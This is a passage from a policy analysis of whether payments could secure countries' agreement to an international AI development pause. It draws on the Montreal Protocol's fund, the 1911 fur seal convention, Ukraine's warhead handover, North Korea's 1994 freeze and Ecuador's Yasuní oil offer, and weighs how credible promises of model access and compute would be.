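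The best evidence for the fund comes from countries that were not eligible for it. Russia and several other formerly communist countries counted as developed, so they had to meet the early deadlines without the fund's money. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland and Bulgaria told the other parties that they could not stop using CFCs and similar chemicals on time. Donors then paid for projects in most of these countries through another fund, the Global Environment Facility, and added money to close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. The other parties had also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, so this case does not isolate the effect of the money either. But the threat of losing trade had not been enough to get governments that were short of cash to meet the deadlines.

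The Kigali Amendment is a newer test. Its ban on trade in HFCs with non-members only starts in 2033, yet 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The ban may already influence governments that plan ahead, but they could have waited several more years. But the offer of money has not convinced everyone. In July, 19 of the 25 parties still outside the amendment were developing countries. The African countries that have not ratified include Libya, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed conflict probably matters more than the size of any grant.

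The grace period and the trade limits might have been enough to get most small countries to sign. But India and China had huge home markets and could have traded with each other, so a trade ban would have hurt them less. The fund very probably brought them in earlier than trade limits alone would have. It also made it possible to demand that poor countries stop using these chemicals entirely, since few of them could have paid for that themselves.

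### The budget that parties agreed in 2026

Developed countries finance the fund according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which mostly reflects national income. The parties negotiate a new budget every three years. For 2024–2026 they agreed on a record $965 million, up from $540 million. About half of the new budget was money left over from the previous period, mainly because the COVID-19 pandemic had delayed projects.

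The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's group of technical experts, first estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion in 2027–2029. It later lowered this to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to another report in allAfrica. At a meeting in Kigali on 7 November 2026, the parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million is carried over and $360 million is new. The total is 57% of the low end of the panel's revised estimate, and new contributions are down by about a quarter.

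Donors' reasons during the preparatory talks in July were that their own budgets were tight and the estimates were too high. Sollberger and colleagues report that Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. New Zealand complained that overestimates left large amounts of money unspent. Several donors wanted the panel to work from the quantities of chemicals countries actually used instead of the maximum the treaty allowed. EIA's finding about the easy targets for 2029 gives this complaint some support.

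China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the panel's estimate. Cuba and several island states pointed out that training technicians and checking imports cost about as much in a country that uses little of the chemicals as in one that uses more. Rwanda, the host in November, asked for an "adequate and predictable" sum and said everything else depended on it. After the parties approved $695 million, many delegates said the amount did not reflect the real and growing needs of the next three years, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat called the amount adequate.

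Donors can argue that nobody needed the unspent money, while recipients can answer that factories take years to convert and that the hardest deadline is still ahead, because almost all use of HCFCs has to end by 2030.

Three more countries ratified the Kigali Amendment between July and mid-November, and no recipient has left the treaty over the new budget, so the smaller budget does not necessarily mean that cooperation is failing. The money is for 2027–2029, so it is too early to know whether recipient governments will comply less. If they do, they can cite the clause that India won in 1990 and argue that the donors did not do what they had agreed to.

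American support for the treaty has outlasted several changes of government. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* reports that Donald Trump signed a bipartisan law restricting HFCs in 2020 and the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by a large majority in 2022. American chemical companies wanted to sell replacements for HFCs, which gave politicians a reason to support the treaty even if they cared little about the climate. AI companies would have no such product to sell during a pause, although some might earn more from existing models.

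### China's place among the recipients

The treaty still classes China, the world's second-largest economy, as a developing country, which gives it more time to reduce HFCs and lets it claim money from the fund. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American advocacy group that opposes the HFC restrictions, objects to both. CEI's *UN Montreal Protocol meeting begins in Nairobi* argues that China's status reflects conditions in 1987 and gives its manufacturers a big advantage over American ones.

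When the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, it required the American government to propose changing China's status. China strongly objected to even discussing this, according to CEI's *Forcing the UN's Hand on China*, and no progress followed. The same article put the expected American share of the $965 million budget at about 20%. If that share applied only to the new money, the United States would pay closer to $100 million than $200 million over three years. This is a tiny amount for the American government, but the idea of paying a rival still caused a dispute in the Senate.

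Once a country has the right to be paid, it is hard to take that right away. Because the process runs on consensus, China can block a change, and it has little reason to give up money and extra time. In July 2026 it questioned the grouping of countries by how much they consume. In the same discussion, the European Union drew attention to Article 10, which obliges only developed countries to contribute but encourages others to do so.

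The treaty's founders could have avoided some of this by stating the income at which a country stops qualifying for payments. A joint AI project would need such a rule even more, because a member that trails at the start of a pause could lead within a few years.

### Paying far more than the cost

The factories that made extra HFC-23 to earn United Nations carbon credits did so because the credits paid far more than it cost to destroy the gas. According to a press release on PR Newswire, destroying the gas cost about $0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credits sold for $13 to $16 on average, at least 65 times as much. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne cost about $2,300 and brought in at least $150,000. Making a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 typically produces about 30 kilograms of HFC-23. Destroying that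 amount earned credits worth more than $4,500, probably well above the price of the refrigerant itself.

The Multilateral Fund would have paid only the cost of destroying HFC-23, which held little interest for China and India because they hoped to extend a credit scheme that paid 65 times as much. In November 2010 they refused to discuss using the fund to destroy the HFC-23 that the credits did not cover, according to EIA's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010). This uncovered HFC-23 made up more than half of all emissions of the gas.

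When the European Union moved to ban the credits, an official at the Chinese government fund that managed the revenue warned that factories would "stop incinerating the gases". EIA's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* called this blackmail. China had earned almost $1.3 billion from the credits by then, enough to pay for destroying all its HFC-23 for decades. The European ban still took effect in 2013. In 2016 India ordered its factories to burn the gas at their own expense, and the Kigali Amendment later required its members to destroy HFC-23.

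However, large amounts of HFC-23 still reach the atmosphere. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) compares atmospheric measurements with the emissions governments report. Factories generated about 23,800 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 while making refrigerants, and governments reported that only 1,003 tonnes escaped. All other known sources bring the expected total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, but the measurements imply about 14,000 tonnes. The treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) had found a similar gap for 2023 and could not explain it with any known source.

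Even at the lowest estimate, about 10,500 tonnes a year, that gap has the warming effect of roughly 155 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about twice the 78 million tonnes that a senior United Nations official says the fund's HFC plans are helping to avoid.

Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that air samples from a South Korean island suggest China kept emitting large amounts of HFC-23 after it ratified the amendment in 2021. About two dozen Chinese factories produce much of the world's HFC-23, and a properly working incinerator destroys 99.9% of it. Nobody has shown which factories are responsible. In Kigali, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily, which will not expose a government that keeps them private.

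Paying governments only the cost of complying does not prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, were rising, although production was supposed to have ended worldwide in 2010. Scientists later traced at least two-fifths of the increase to eastern China, whose government had accepted $150 million to close its CFC factories. Emissions fell after scientists published their findings and the Chinese authorities inspected and prosecuted producers. The government had probably kept its bargain by closing the registered factories, while private companies opened secret ones because CFC-11 was cheaper than the substitutes.

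### What a pause has in common with this case

It helps that AI development, like the production of these chemicals, takes place at relatively few sites, and that a handful of countries make the equipment. A joint project could use a committee like the fund's to assess the cost of idle data centres, and could refuse to pay for chips that a member installed after a cut-off date. Some proposals would also limit AI trade, much as the treaty limits trade in CFCs.

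Concern about AI may also be distributed among governments much as concern about ozone was. American officials in the 1980s estimated that protecting the ozone layer would save their country far more than it cost, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. The United States would have gained from acting even if others had done less, so its offer to pay was credible. In the treaty models, payments work best under these conditions. A pause would need at least one rich government to be as convinced about AI, and as of December 2026 neither the United States nor China has shown that it is.

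The losses are much less alike. India and China could still have refrigerators after giving up a chemical, but a member that pauses loses whatever the next model would have done, and existing models are at best a partial substitute. The sums also differ greatly, since companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, while the fund's donors are arguing over $120 million a year in new money.

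No government needed CFCs to defend itself. If China had kept using them while others stopped, American forces would have been no weaker. The fund never had to compensate a government for falling behind a rival, so its success is almost no evidence that compensation could overcome what would probably be the main objection to a pause.

The grace period would also be hard to copy. The treaty could let India and China increase their use of CFCs for a decade because their use was small and the damage built up slowly. A project could give the same exemption to members that are far behind in AI, but not to a dissenting member that could train a dangerous model within months.

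Secret AI development also leaves no trace in the atmosphere for scientists in another country to measure. The CFC-11 factories were discovered because researchers were sampling the atmosphere, which they could do without anyone's permission. Inspectors monitoring an AI pause would need access to data centres, and a member could refuse it.

The length of a pause would also affect its funding. The Montreal Protocol fund's work should eventually end, and its estimated need falls to between $600 million and $700 million by 2033–2035. A six-month pause could be simpler to fund, because the payers could put all the money into a fund before the pause began. A ten-year pause funded through three-year budgets like the treaty's would need at least three renewals, and at each one the payers could offer less than the experts had recommended.

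## Whether governments paid to give something up kept the bargain

The Montreal Protocol's fund mostly helped countries replace one chemical with another. A pause would require a member to give something up without a full replacement. Governments have sometimes made such bargains. Japan and Canada stopped hunting fur seals at sea in 1911. Ukraine exchanged its long-range nuclear warheads for fuel, aid and promises between 1994 and 1996, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme from 1994 to 2002. Ecuador offered in 2007 to leave a large oil field untouched, but hardly anyone paid.

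### A share of the sealskins

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend the rest of the year at sea. Most belong to the American herd on the Pribilof Islands, off Alaska. One male mates with many females, so hunters on land can kill surplus males without slowing the herd's growth. Hunters at sea killed any seal they found. *Fur Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, 1786-1965* (Riley, 1967) explains that many of the seals they shot sank before anyone could retrieve them, and that many others were females whose pups then starved on the islands. Hunters took almost a million skins at sea between 1868 and 1909. The herd fell from at least 2.5 million in 1786 to below 150,000.

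The United States wanted to stop this, but an international tribunal ruled in 1893 that it had no authority over foreign sealers more than three miles from shore. Most of the ships were Canadian, and Britain, which ran Canada's foreign policy, refused for years to agree to a ban. *The North Pacific Sealing Convention*, a 1911 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, describes a reported compromise from 1898 in which the United States would have given Britain a large interest in the herd and at least half a million dollars for abandoning the business. The talks failed because of a dispute over Alaska's border.

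Japanese ships began hunting the American herd in 1901. The tribunal's rules limited Canadian sealers but did not bind the Japanese, who were soon sending 30 to 50 ships a year. A ban without Japan had become useless, and Japan expected whatever Canada got. The editorial's explanation is that Japanese sealers were making money and had fewer rules to follow than their competitors. This is simpler than the explanation the case might suggest to critics of compensation, who warn that a government may enlarge an activity that others may pay it to stop.

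Britain also demanded money for the losses of Canadian sealers. The United States refused to pay anyone for leaving a business that was no longer profitable and would end anyway once the seals were gone. Instead, it offered Canada a recoverable cash advance on its share of future skins. Canada did not obviously gain by waiting. The catch at sea fell from about 28,600 skins in 1898 to 12,700 in 1911, and the advance was less than half the sum reported in 1898.

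The final terms are in govinfo's *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911). The United States and Russia would each give 15% of the skins taken on their islands to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan would give 10% of the skins from its own small herd to each of the other three countries. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan.

Canada and Japan had some protection if the Americans killed few seals or none. In a poor year the United States still owed each of them 1,000 skins, and in a year with no commercial killing it owed each $10,000, which it could later recover in skins with 4% interest. It owed nothing if the herd fell below 100,000. Canada and Japan needed this protection within a year of the convention taking effect, because Congress suspended commercial killing for five years in 1912.

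Cheating was hard to hide or profit from. The United States, Russia and Japan patrolled the waters around their herds, and any member's navy could seize another member's sealing ship, although only the ship's own government could try the crew. Members also closed their ports to sealers and banned imports of skins without an official mark. The catch at sea dropped to 205 skins in 1912, all taken by indigenous hunters, whom the convention exempted. Herrington reports in *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources* that the seal population had roughly doubled by 1916.

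The payments grew because the herd grew. In 1935 the United States took 57,296 skins on the Pribilof Islands and owed Canada and Japan a combined 30% of them, or about 17,200. That was more than all the ships had caught at sea in 1911, and neither country had to send out a ship to get them.

The United States, the paying government, did less well, at least for a time. *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Johnson)* reports that it lost $780,872 on its seal service in the fiscal years 1923 to 1927, while Britain and Japan each received credits of $273,038. American officials were nevertheless pleased with the convention and did not want to change it.

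In January 1926, three weeks after members first became free to give notice, Japan asked for a conference to revise the terms of the 1911 seal convention. Matsudaira argued in *The Japanese Ambassador (Matsudaira) to the Secretary of State* that the number of seals had grown from about 140,000 to 840,000 and that about 400,000 of them were now damaging Japanese fisheries. Japan wanted either some hunting at sea or a larger kill on the Pribilof Islands. The Americans replied that their seals did not cross the ocean, and offered a joint study. Japan's ambassador told them that the Japanese public had disliked the convention since 1911.

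Yet Japan stayed for another 14 years. It gave notice in October 1940, and Grew (1940), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded its proposals for a new treaty that would legalize hunting at sea and end the sharing of skins among members. In a telegram the following June, Grew suggested that Japan might be retaliating for the United States ending a commercial treaty, or might hope for large profits. But he noted that Japan had given the same reasons for years, and that American import rules would probably keep the skins out of their main market.

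The convention ended in October 1941. Wartime restrictions then kept sealers in port, and Canada and the United States protected the Pribilof herd under a separate agreement until all four countries signed a similar convention in 1957.

Japan was still receiving its share when it left the convention, but it had much more to gain by leaving than it did in 1911. It had given up the right to hunt a herd that was dying out, and by 1926 that herd was six times as large. A pause could likewise increase what a member would gain by leaving, but it would lack the convention's main advantage. Seals multiply if people leave them alone, so restraint funded the compensation, while holding off on training an AI model brings in no money to compensate anyone.

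### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a larger number of short-range ones. It had the world's third-largest arsenal but could not readily use it, because Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine sent the short-range warheads to Russia by May 1992, before the two governments had agreed on any payment. That month it also promised to give up the long-range ones, but it then slowed the process.

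Ukrainian politicians wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling missiles, and protection against Russia. At the start of 1993, Russia offered some protection. The head of the Russian delegation wrote in *Russia in Global Affairs* that President Boris Yeltsin was ready to give security guarantees in advance, but that they would take effect only once Ukraine had joined START I, which required cuts in the Soviet arsenal, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November the Ukrainian parliament approved START I, but attached conditions that would have let Ukraine keep more than half of the long-range warheads for the time being.

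The presidents of Russia, Ukraine and the United States reached a deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. The National Security Archive's *Trilateral Statement* (1994) sets out the first exchange. Within ten months, Russia would deliver power station fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the exchange, and would deduct it from what it owed Russia under another uranium contract. A Ukrainian document held by the University of Maryland also lists at least $175 million in American aid for dismantling weapons, with the possibility of more.

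Neither side had to trust the other for long. govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) records that the presidents wanted Ukraine's warheads and Russia's fuel to move at the same time, so either country could stop if the other did. Russia could count the warheads as they arrived, and Ukrainian monitors watched them being dismantled to make sure Russia did not add them to its own arsenal. A document in the National Security Archive gives Ukraine 28½ months to send all the warheads. The last one left on 1 June 1996, almost exactly on time, and Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes* says the exchange went "fairly smoothly" apart from minor hiccups.

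This is about as good an outcome as supporters of compensation could hope for. A reluctant government received fuel and money on schedule and gave up every warhead. Disarming also had real costs, since someone had to pay to destroy the missiles and their silos, and the uranium was worth money.

Critics can reply that Ukraine got better terms by delaying. Ukraine had given up the short-range warheads without an agreement, and almost two years later, in January 1994, the governments were still negotiating over the uranium in them. It got a price and a timetable for the long-range warheads, which it had kept. But Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had caused less trouble over their own warheads, were also to receive compensation, so governments that had not held out gained too, as they did with the ozone fund.

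Ukraine's delay in giving up its nuclear weapons probably improved its terms, but most of what it received covered the value of the uranium and the cost of dismantling, so there is little sign that it made a large profit. Its bargaining position was also weaker than the size of the arsenal suggests, because it would have needed years and a lot of money to turn the warheads into a usable force of its own. A member with a working frontier AI programme would be giving up something it could already use, so it would ask for more.

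Of everything Ukraine received for giving up its nuclear weapons, it cared most about the security promises, which turned out to be worth the least. In Budapest in December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult each other if a dispute arose. They did not promise to defend it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. According to Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025), the other signatories did too little to stop Russia.

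Ukraine received the reactor fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but the security assurances had to last for decades after the last warhead was gone. It is hard to know whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the war, since Russia held the launch codes. But a government deciding today whether to hand over its chips or model weights in return for a promise of protection would certainly think of Ukraine. If it only had to pause, it would at least keep the means to start again.

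### North Korea's frozen reactors

In 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by the following summer the United States was considering air strikes on its nuclear site at Yongbyon. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes the agreement that ended this crisis in October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop operating and building reactors that could make plutonium for bombs in exchange for two reactors of a less dangerous type.

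An international consortium called KEDO, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, was to build the new reactors. Until the first was ready, it would also supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy that North Korea was giving up. The reactors would produce 2,000 megawatts between them and were due by 2003, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2001). According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the United States would also give formal assurances that it would not threaten North Korea with nuclear weapons, and the two countries would reduce trade barriers and eventually exchange ambassadors.

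Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, with seals and cameras on the equipment. They could not search the rest of the country. The agreement also delayed by at least five years their inspection of suspected waste sites, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had already made. Dismantling the old reactors and removing about 8,000 used fuel rods would come even later. The rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in North Korea under guard.

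Both sides soon fell behind. Congress was slow to approve money for the oil, and shipments often arrived late. The reactor contract needed 14 additional protocols. When negotiators had finished five, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* mentioned "periodic deadlocks" but found that the nuclear parts of the agreement were moving forward. Work slowed after a North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea in 1996, and again after North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998. KEDO poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in August 2002, when the first reactor should have been almost finished. Meanwhile, North Korea would not let inspectors start investigating its past plutonium production. The inspectors expected the investigation to take several years, and KEDO could not deliver the main reactor parts until it was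 finished.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. They said North Korean officials had admitted this, which North Korea denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted its old reactor, extracted plutonium from the fuel rods and tested a bomb in 2006. KEDO gave up on the new reactors that year without completing either.

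On the favourable reading, payment worked for as long as it continued. North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. Two larger reactors under construction at Yongbyon and Taechon deteriorated so badly during the freeze that North Korea never finished them, so part of the benefit outlasted the agreement. The oil cost the United States about $400 million, or roughly $50 million a year, far less than a war would have cost.

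On the other reading, North Korea learned that threats bring rewards. It was offered two modern reactors after announcing that it would leave a treaty, while governments that had kept to the treaty got no such offer. It appears to have looked for enrichment equipment abroad while the oil was still arriving. In 2007 the United States and four other governments promised it up to a million tonnes of oil, or aid of the same value, for shutting down and disabling the same site it had agreed to freeze under the earlier deal.

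The evidence suggests that paying North Korea prevented only the activities that inspectors could see. Nobody knows whether North Korea would have stayed away from enrichment if the reactors had arrived on time. It may have wanted a second route to a bomb regardless, or insurance in case the deal, which was already behind schedule, failed. An AI pause would have the same weakness if inspectors could visit only the data centres that a member had declared.

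North Korea was also an enemy of the governments that paid it, whereas a dissenting member of a joint project would probably be an ally or at least a partner. This makes North Korea a harder test than most projects would face. But it may be the closest of the four cases to a pause that included both the United States and China.

### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuní National Park, an area of Amazon rainforest that has exceptionally many species and is home to some Indigenous groups that avoid contact with outsiders. In return, he asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, which according to the Convention on Biological Diversity was half the revenue Ecuador would lose.

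The price may have been reasonable. Correa's government estimated that the plan would prevent about 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, so donors would pay about $9 a tonne. Buyers of HFC-23 credits were paying $13 to $16 at the time. But other countries might have pumped more oil to replace Ecuador's, which would have reduced the benefit.

Ecuador tried to make its promise credible. In August 2010, it set up a trust fund with the United Nations Development Programme, which managed the money, according to UNDP (2013). Contributors would get certificates guaranteeing that the government would keep the oil underground indefinitely, as acamedia.info's *Ecuador Yasuni ITT-Trust Fund* explains, and could reclaim their money if a later government drilled. Checking would have been easy because an oil field's roads, wells and pipelines are hard to hide.

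By August 2013 Ecuador had received only $13.3 million, or 0.37% of what it wanted, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013). Amazon Watch, a campaign group, counted another $116 million in pledges, which would have brought the total to less than 4%. The fundraising campaign had cost $7.3 million. Correa ended the plan and said that "the world has failed us" and, according to PBS (2013), that "we weren't asking for charity".

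Contributors to Ecuador's Yasuni fund seem to have got most of their money back. UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window* shows that the balance of one part of the fund fell from $7.7 million to $1.3 million in 2014. The fund spent only $2,143 that year, so the rest of the drop was probably refunds.

Several things kept donors away. Each country could free-ride on the others' contributions. Germany had shown early interest but backed away after its development minister, Dirk Niebel, objected to paying a country for not doing something and worried that other oil producers would ask for the same. Some people heard the offer as a threat to drill unless the world paid. Correa also kept preparing to drill in case the money did not come, which was prudent but made the promise look less firm.

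Ecuador began pumping oil from the field in 2016. In August 2023 about 59% of voters chose to stop, in a referendum that environmental groups had spent ten years trying to get. No foreign government had offered to replace the revenue, which the state oil company put at more than a billion dollars a year. The government closed the first well in August 2024, when the court's one-year deadline ran out, and estimated that it would need more than five years to close the rest.

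Ecuadorians had also favoured the original plan. According to Amazon Watch, polls in 2013 found that 90% wanted to leave the oil alone. In a joint AI project, voters who fear the technology might likewise push a reluctant government towards a pause, which could cost the other members less than paying that government to agree.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Given up | Payment promised | Who could check | Did it arrive? | How long it held | What ended it |
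|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals, 1911 | Hunting at sea by Japan and Canada | 15% each of American and Russian skins, with $200,000 each in advance | Naval patrols and customs officers | Yes | Almost 30 years | Japan gave notice in 1940 |
| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 long-range warheads | Reactor fuel, at least $175 million in aid, security assurances | Russia counted warheads and Ukrainians watched the dismantling | Fuel and aid, yes | Handover complete in 1996, assurances broken in 2014 | Russia annexed Crimea |
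| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production | 500,000 tonnes of oil a year and two reactors | International inspectors, at declared sites only | Most of the oil, often late, but no reactor | Eight years | Enrichment dispute, then an end to the oil |
| Ecuador, 2007 | Drilling in one oil field | $3.6 billion | Almost anyone | 0.37% of it | Ecuador withdrew the offer after six years | Lack of contributions |

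Half of the bargains in this table succeeded, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often such bargains succeed in general. These are famous, well-documented cases with very different terms, and a different selection would give a different rate. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and eight years later Western air forces helped to overthrow its government. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015, and the United States left that deal in 2018. Any such list also omits offers that governments turned down in private. With so few cases, we cannot separate the effect of one term from the effects of the others, so the explanations that follow are at best plausible.

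Continuing payments have an advantage over a single sum, because the recipient has something to lose at every stage. But North Korea's oil was a continuing payment too, and that bargain lasted less than a third as long as the seal convention. One difference is that American officials already had the skins at the end of each season and only had to pass on a fixed share, while KEDO had to ask governments for new money every year. Paying compensation from a share of what existing AI models earn would be more like the seal arrangement, while relying on annual grants from parliaments would be more like funding the oil.

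Good verification was not enough by itself. Ecuador's promise would have been the easiest of the four to check, but it attracted the least money. Verification worked best where cheating also became less profitable. A Japanese captain who avoided the patrols in the 1920s would still have had trouble selling his skins, because the import ban closed the main markets to them. North Korea's enrichment programme, by contrast, did not depend on customers.

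Ukraine's handover lasted because Ukraine could not take the warheads back, while the North Korean freeze collapsed within weeks because everything needed to restart was still there. A pause is by definition a freeze, so it too can be reversed. Such an agreement can still last, since sealers could have gone back to sea in any year and for almost three decades did not. But Japan's exit from the seal convention took effect only after a year's notice, which would have been long enough to negotiate, whereas North Korea gave no meaningful warning.

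Late deliveries gave North Korea an excuse for its own delays and made the remaining promises less believable. Ukraine and Russia avoided this by exchanging warheads for fuel in small batches, so a late delivery would have put only one batch at risk. This would not have worked with North Korea, because a reactor cannot be delivered in such small batches.

In two of the four cases, the paying side failed first. Donors never funded Ecuador's plan, and Russia broke its promise to Ukraine long after Ukraine had kept its own. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, found a similar problem in the Montreal Protocol. He argues that where countries have to enforce an agreement themselves, compensation alone has virtually no effect on how much cooperation they can sustain, because someone still has to make the rich countries pay. He also argues that penalties often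 need to be combined with payments, because helping poor countries with the costs makes it fairer to threaten them. The seal convention combined payment in skins with an import ban from the start, and it lasted the longest.

None of these bargains covered an activity that was improving as quickly as AI. Japan's reward for leaving grew over 30 years, roughly as fast as the seals bred. For a member of a paused AI project, the reward for leaving could grow as much in a year or two if better chips and published research made it easier to restart alone.

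## Whether promised model access and compute can be both credible and safe

If leaving a pause grows more tempting with time, the other members could promise a dissenting member something that also grows in value, such as computing time or access to the project's next models. But it is hard to make such a promise both believable and safe. The recipient may doubt that the access will last if the others can cut it off, but if they cannot, it may be able to use the access to build frontier models of its own.

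### What an uncertain promise is worth

Suppose access to a future model would be worth 100 to a member today but will arrive in three years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, it is worth 100 ÷ 1.05³, or about 86. If there is only a 50% chance that the other members will keep their promise, it is worth about 43. In this example, doubt lowers the value far more than delay does. Delivery after one year instead of three would raise the value from 43 to only 48, while raising the chance of delivery from 50% to 90% would bring it to 78.

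An even chance that the leading member keeps its promise can also be worth less than it seems, if that member would share access only while it had no decisive lead. Suppose that in three years the leader is equally likely to be level with the recipient or far ahead. Access is worth 40 to the recipient if they are level, since it then has good models of its own, and 160 if the leader is far ahead, so the average is still 100. But if the leader would share only when they are level, the recipient has a half chance of getting 40 and otherwise gets nothing, which is worth about 17 today.

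### Why a leader might stop paying

Governments usually keep promises to each other because the other side could retaliate or refuse the next deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that reputation would be the great powers' main reason to comply with a limit. It adds that a reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, which is uncertain. A government whose AI could do nearly all of its country's work might need few trading partners, and if that AI also protected it from attack, it would have little to fear from retaliation.

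Something similar happened on a smaller scale with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. The treaty allowed withdrawal, so the United States broke no promise. But a government counting on access to a model would lose as much from a lawful withdrawal as from a broken promise.

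*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models what happens when a leader pays a trailing state to stay out of an AI race. Suppose the trailing state falls one step further behind each year and can no longer compete once it is four steps behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying, so the trailing state would restart its programme at three steps, while it still could. The leader expects this and stops paying at two steps. The trailing state expects that and restarts at one, so the deal never gets started. A single large payment also fails, because the recipient can take the money and keep racing.

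The leader could instead hand over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap then stays the same, and the trailing state can always threaten to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep sharing. Both states also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader tries out untested technology. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, this works when the trailing state is two steps behind. If it is one step behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather not share.

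Only part of this applies to a pause. Cash deals fail in the model because the gap keeps growing, but the leader also stops during a pause that everyone observes. Cash deals should therefore be more stable during a pause than in the model, and the danger would come when development restarts. API access would probably work more like cash than like shared technology, because the recipient does not learn how to build the AI model. The leader in the theoretical model also never shares its last discovery, transformative AI itself. Stafford and Trager therefore explain why a leader might keep sharing older technology, but not why it would share a system that had already given it a decisive advantage.

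In another version, the trailing state cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader is supposed to hand something over on fixed dates. If a date passes without a delivery, the recipient cannot tell whether the leader is cheating or has made no new discovery. This would happen repeatedly during a pause, because the project would have no new models to deliver.

### How access changed in late 2026

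A government can change the terms of remote access without physical access to the chips, as the United States did in November 2026. Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

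Washington had not promised China this access, so the rule is weak evidence of whether the United States keeps its promises. It does show that rented computing time is easy to withdraw and that companies had used it to build competing models. It also illustrates a tactic Dennis and colleagues warn about, in which a leading state introduces new trade controls and then offers to relax them as its side of a bargain. If Washington offered licences under this rule in return for a pause, Beijing could reply that the offer only restored access its companies had in October.

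AI companies also change who can use their best models. On 9 November, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Three weeks later, Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A government with a contract for "the next model" might have received a restricted version or nothing at all. The reason may well have been sound, but the government would have found it hard to distinguish from a pretext.

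### Ways to make the promise firmer

One remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit and gives it to the recipient if the payer defaults. Suppose the leading member deposits 60 as security for access worth 100. With an even chance of default, the promise is then worth about 69 today instead of 43. But the recipient would get money just when it most wanted the model. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a default. If the project withheld a model because it had failed a safety test, both sides would claim the deposit. The third party would also need to be outside the leader's control.

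Shares that a member already owns are somewhat more secure, but only if courts can protect them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) repeats a warning that a company with enormous AI profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A government would be even harder to sue, because it can change its own laws.

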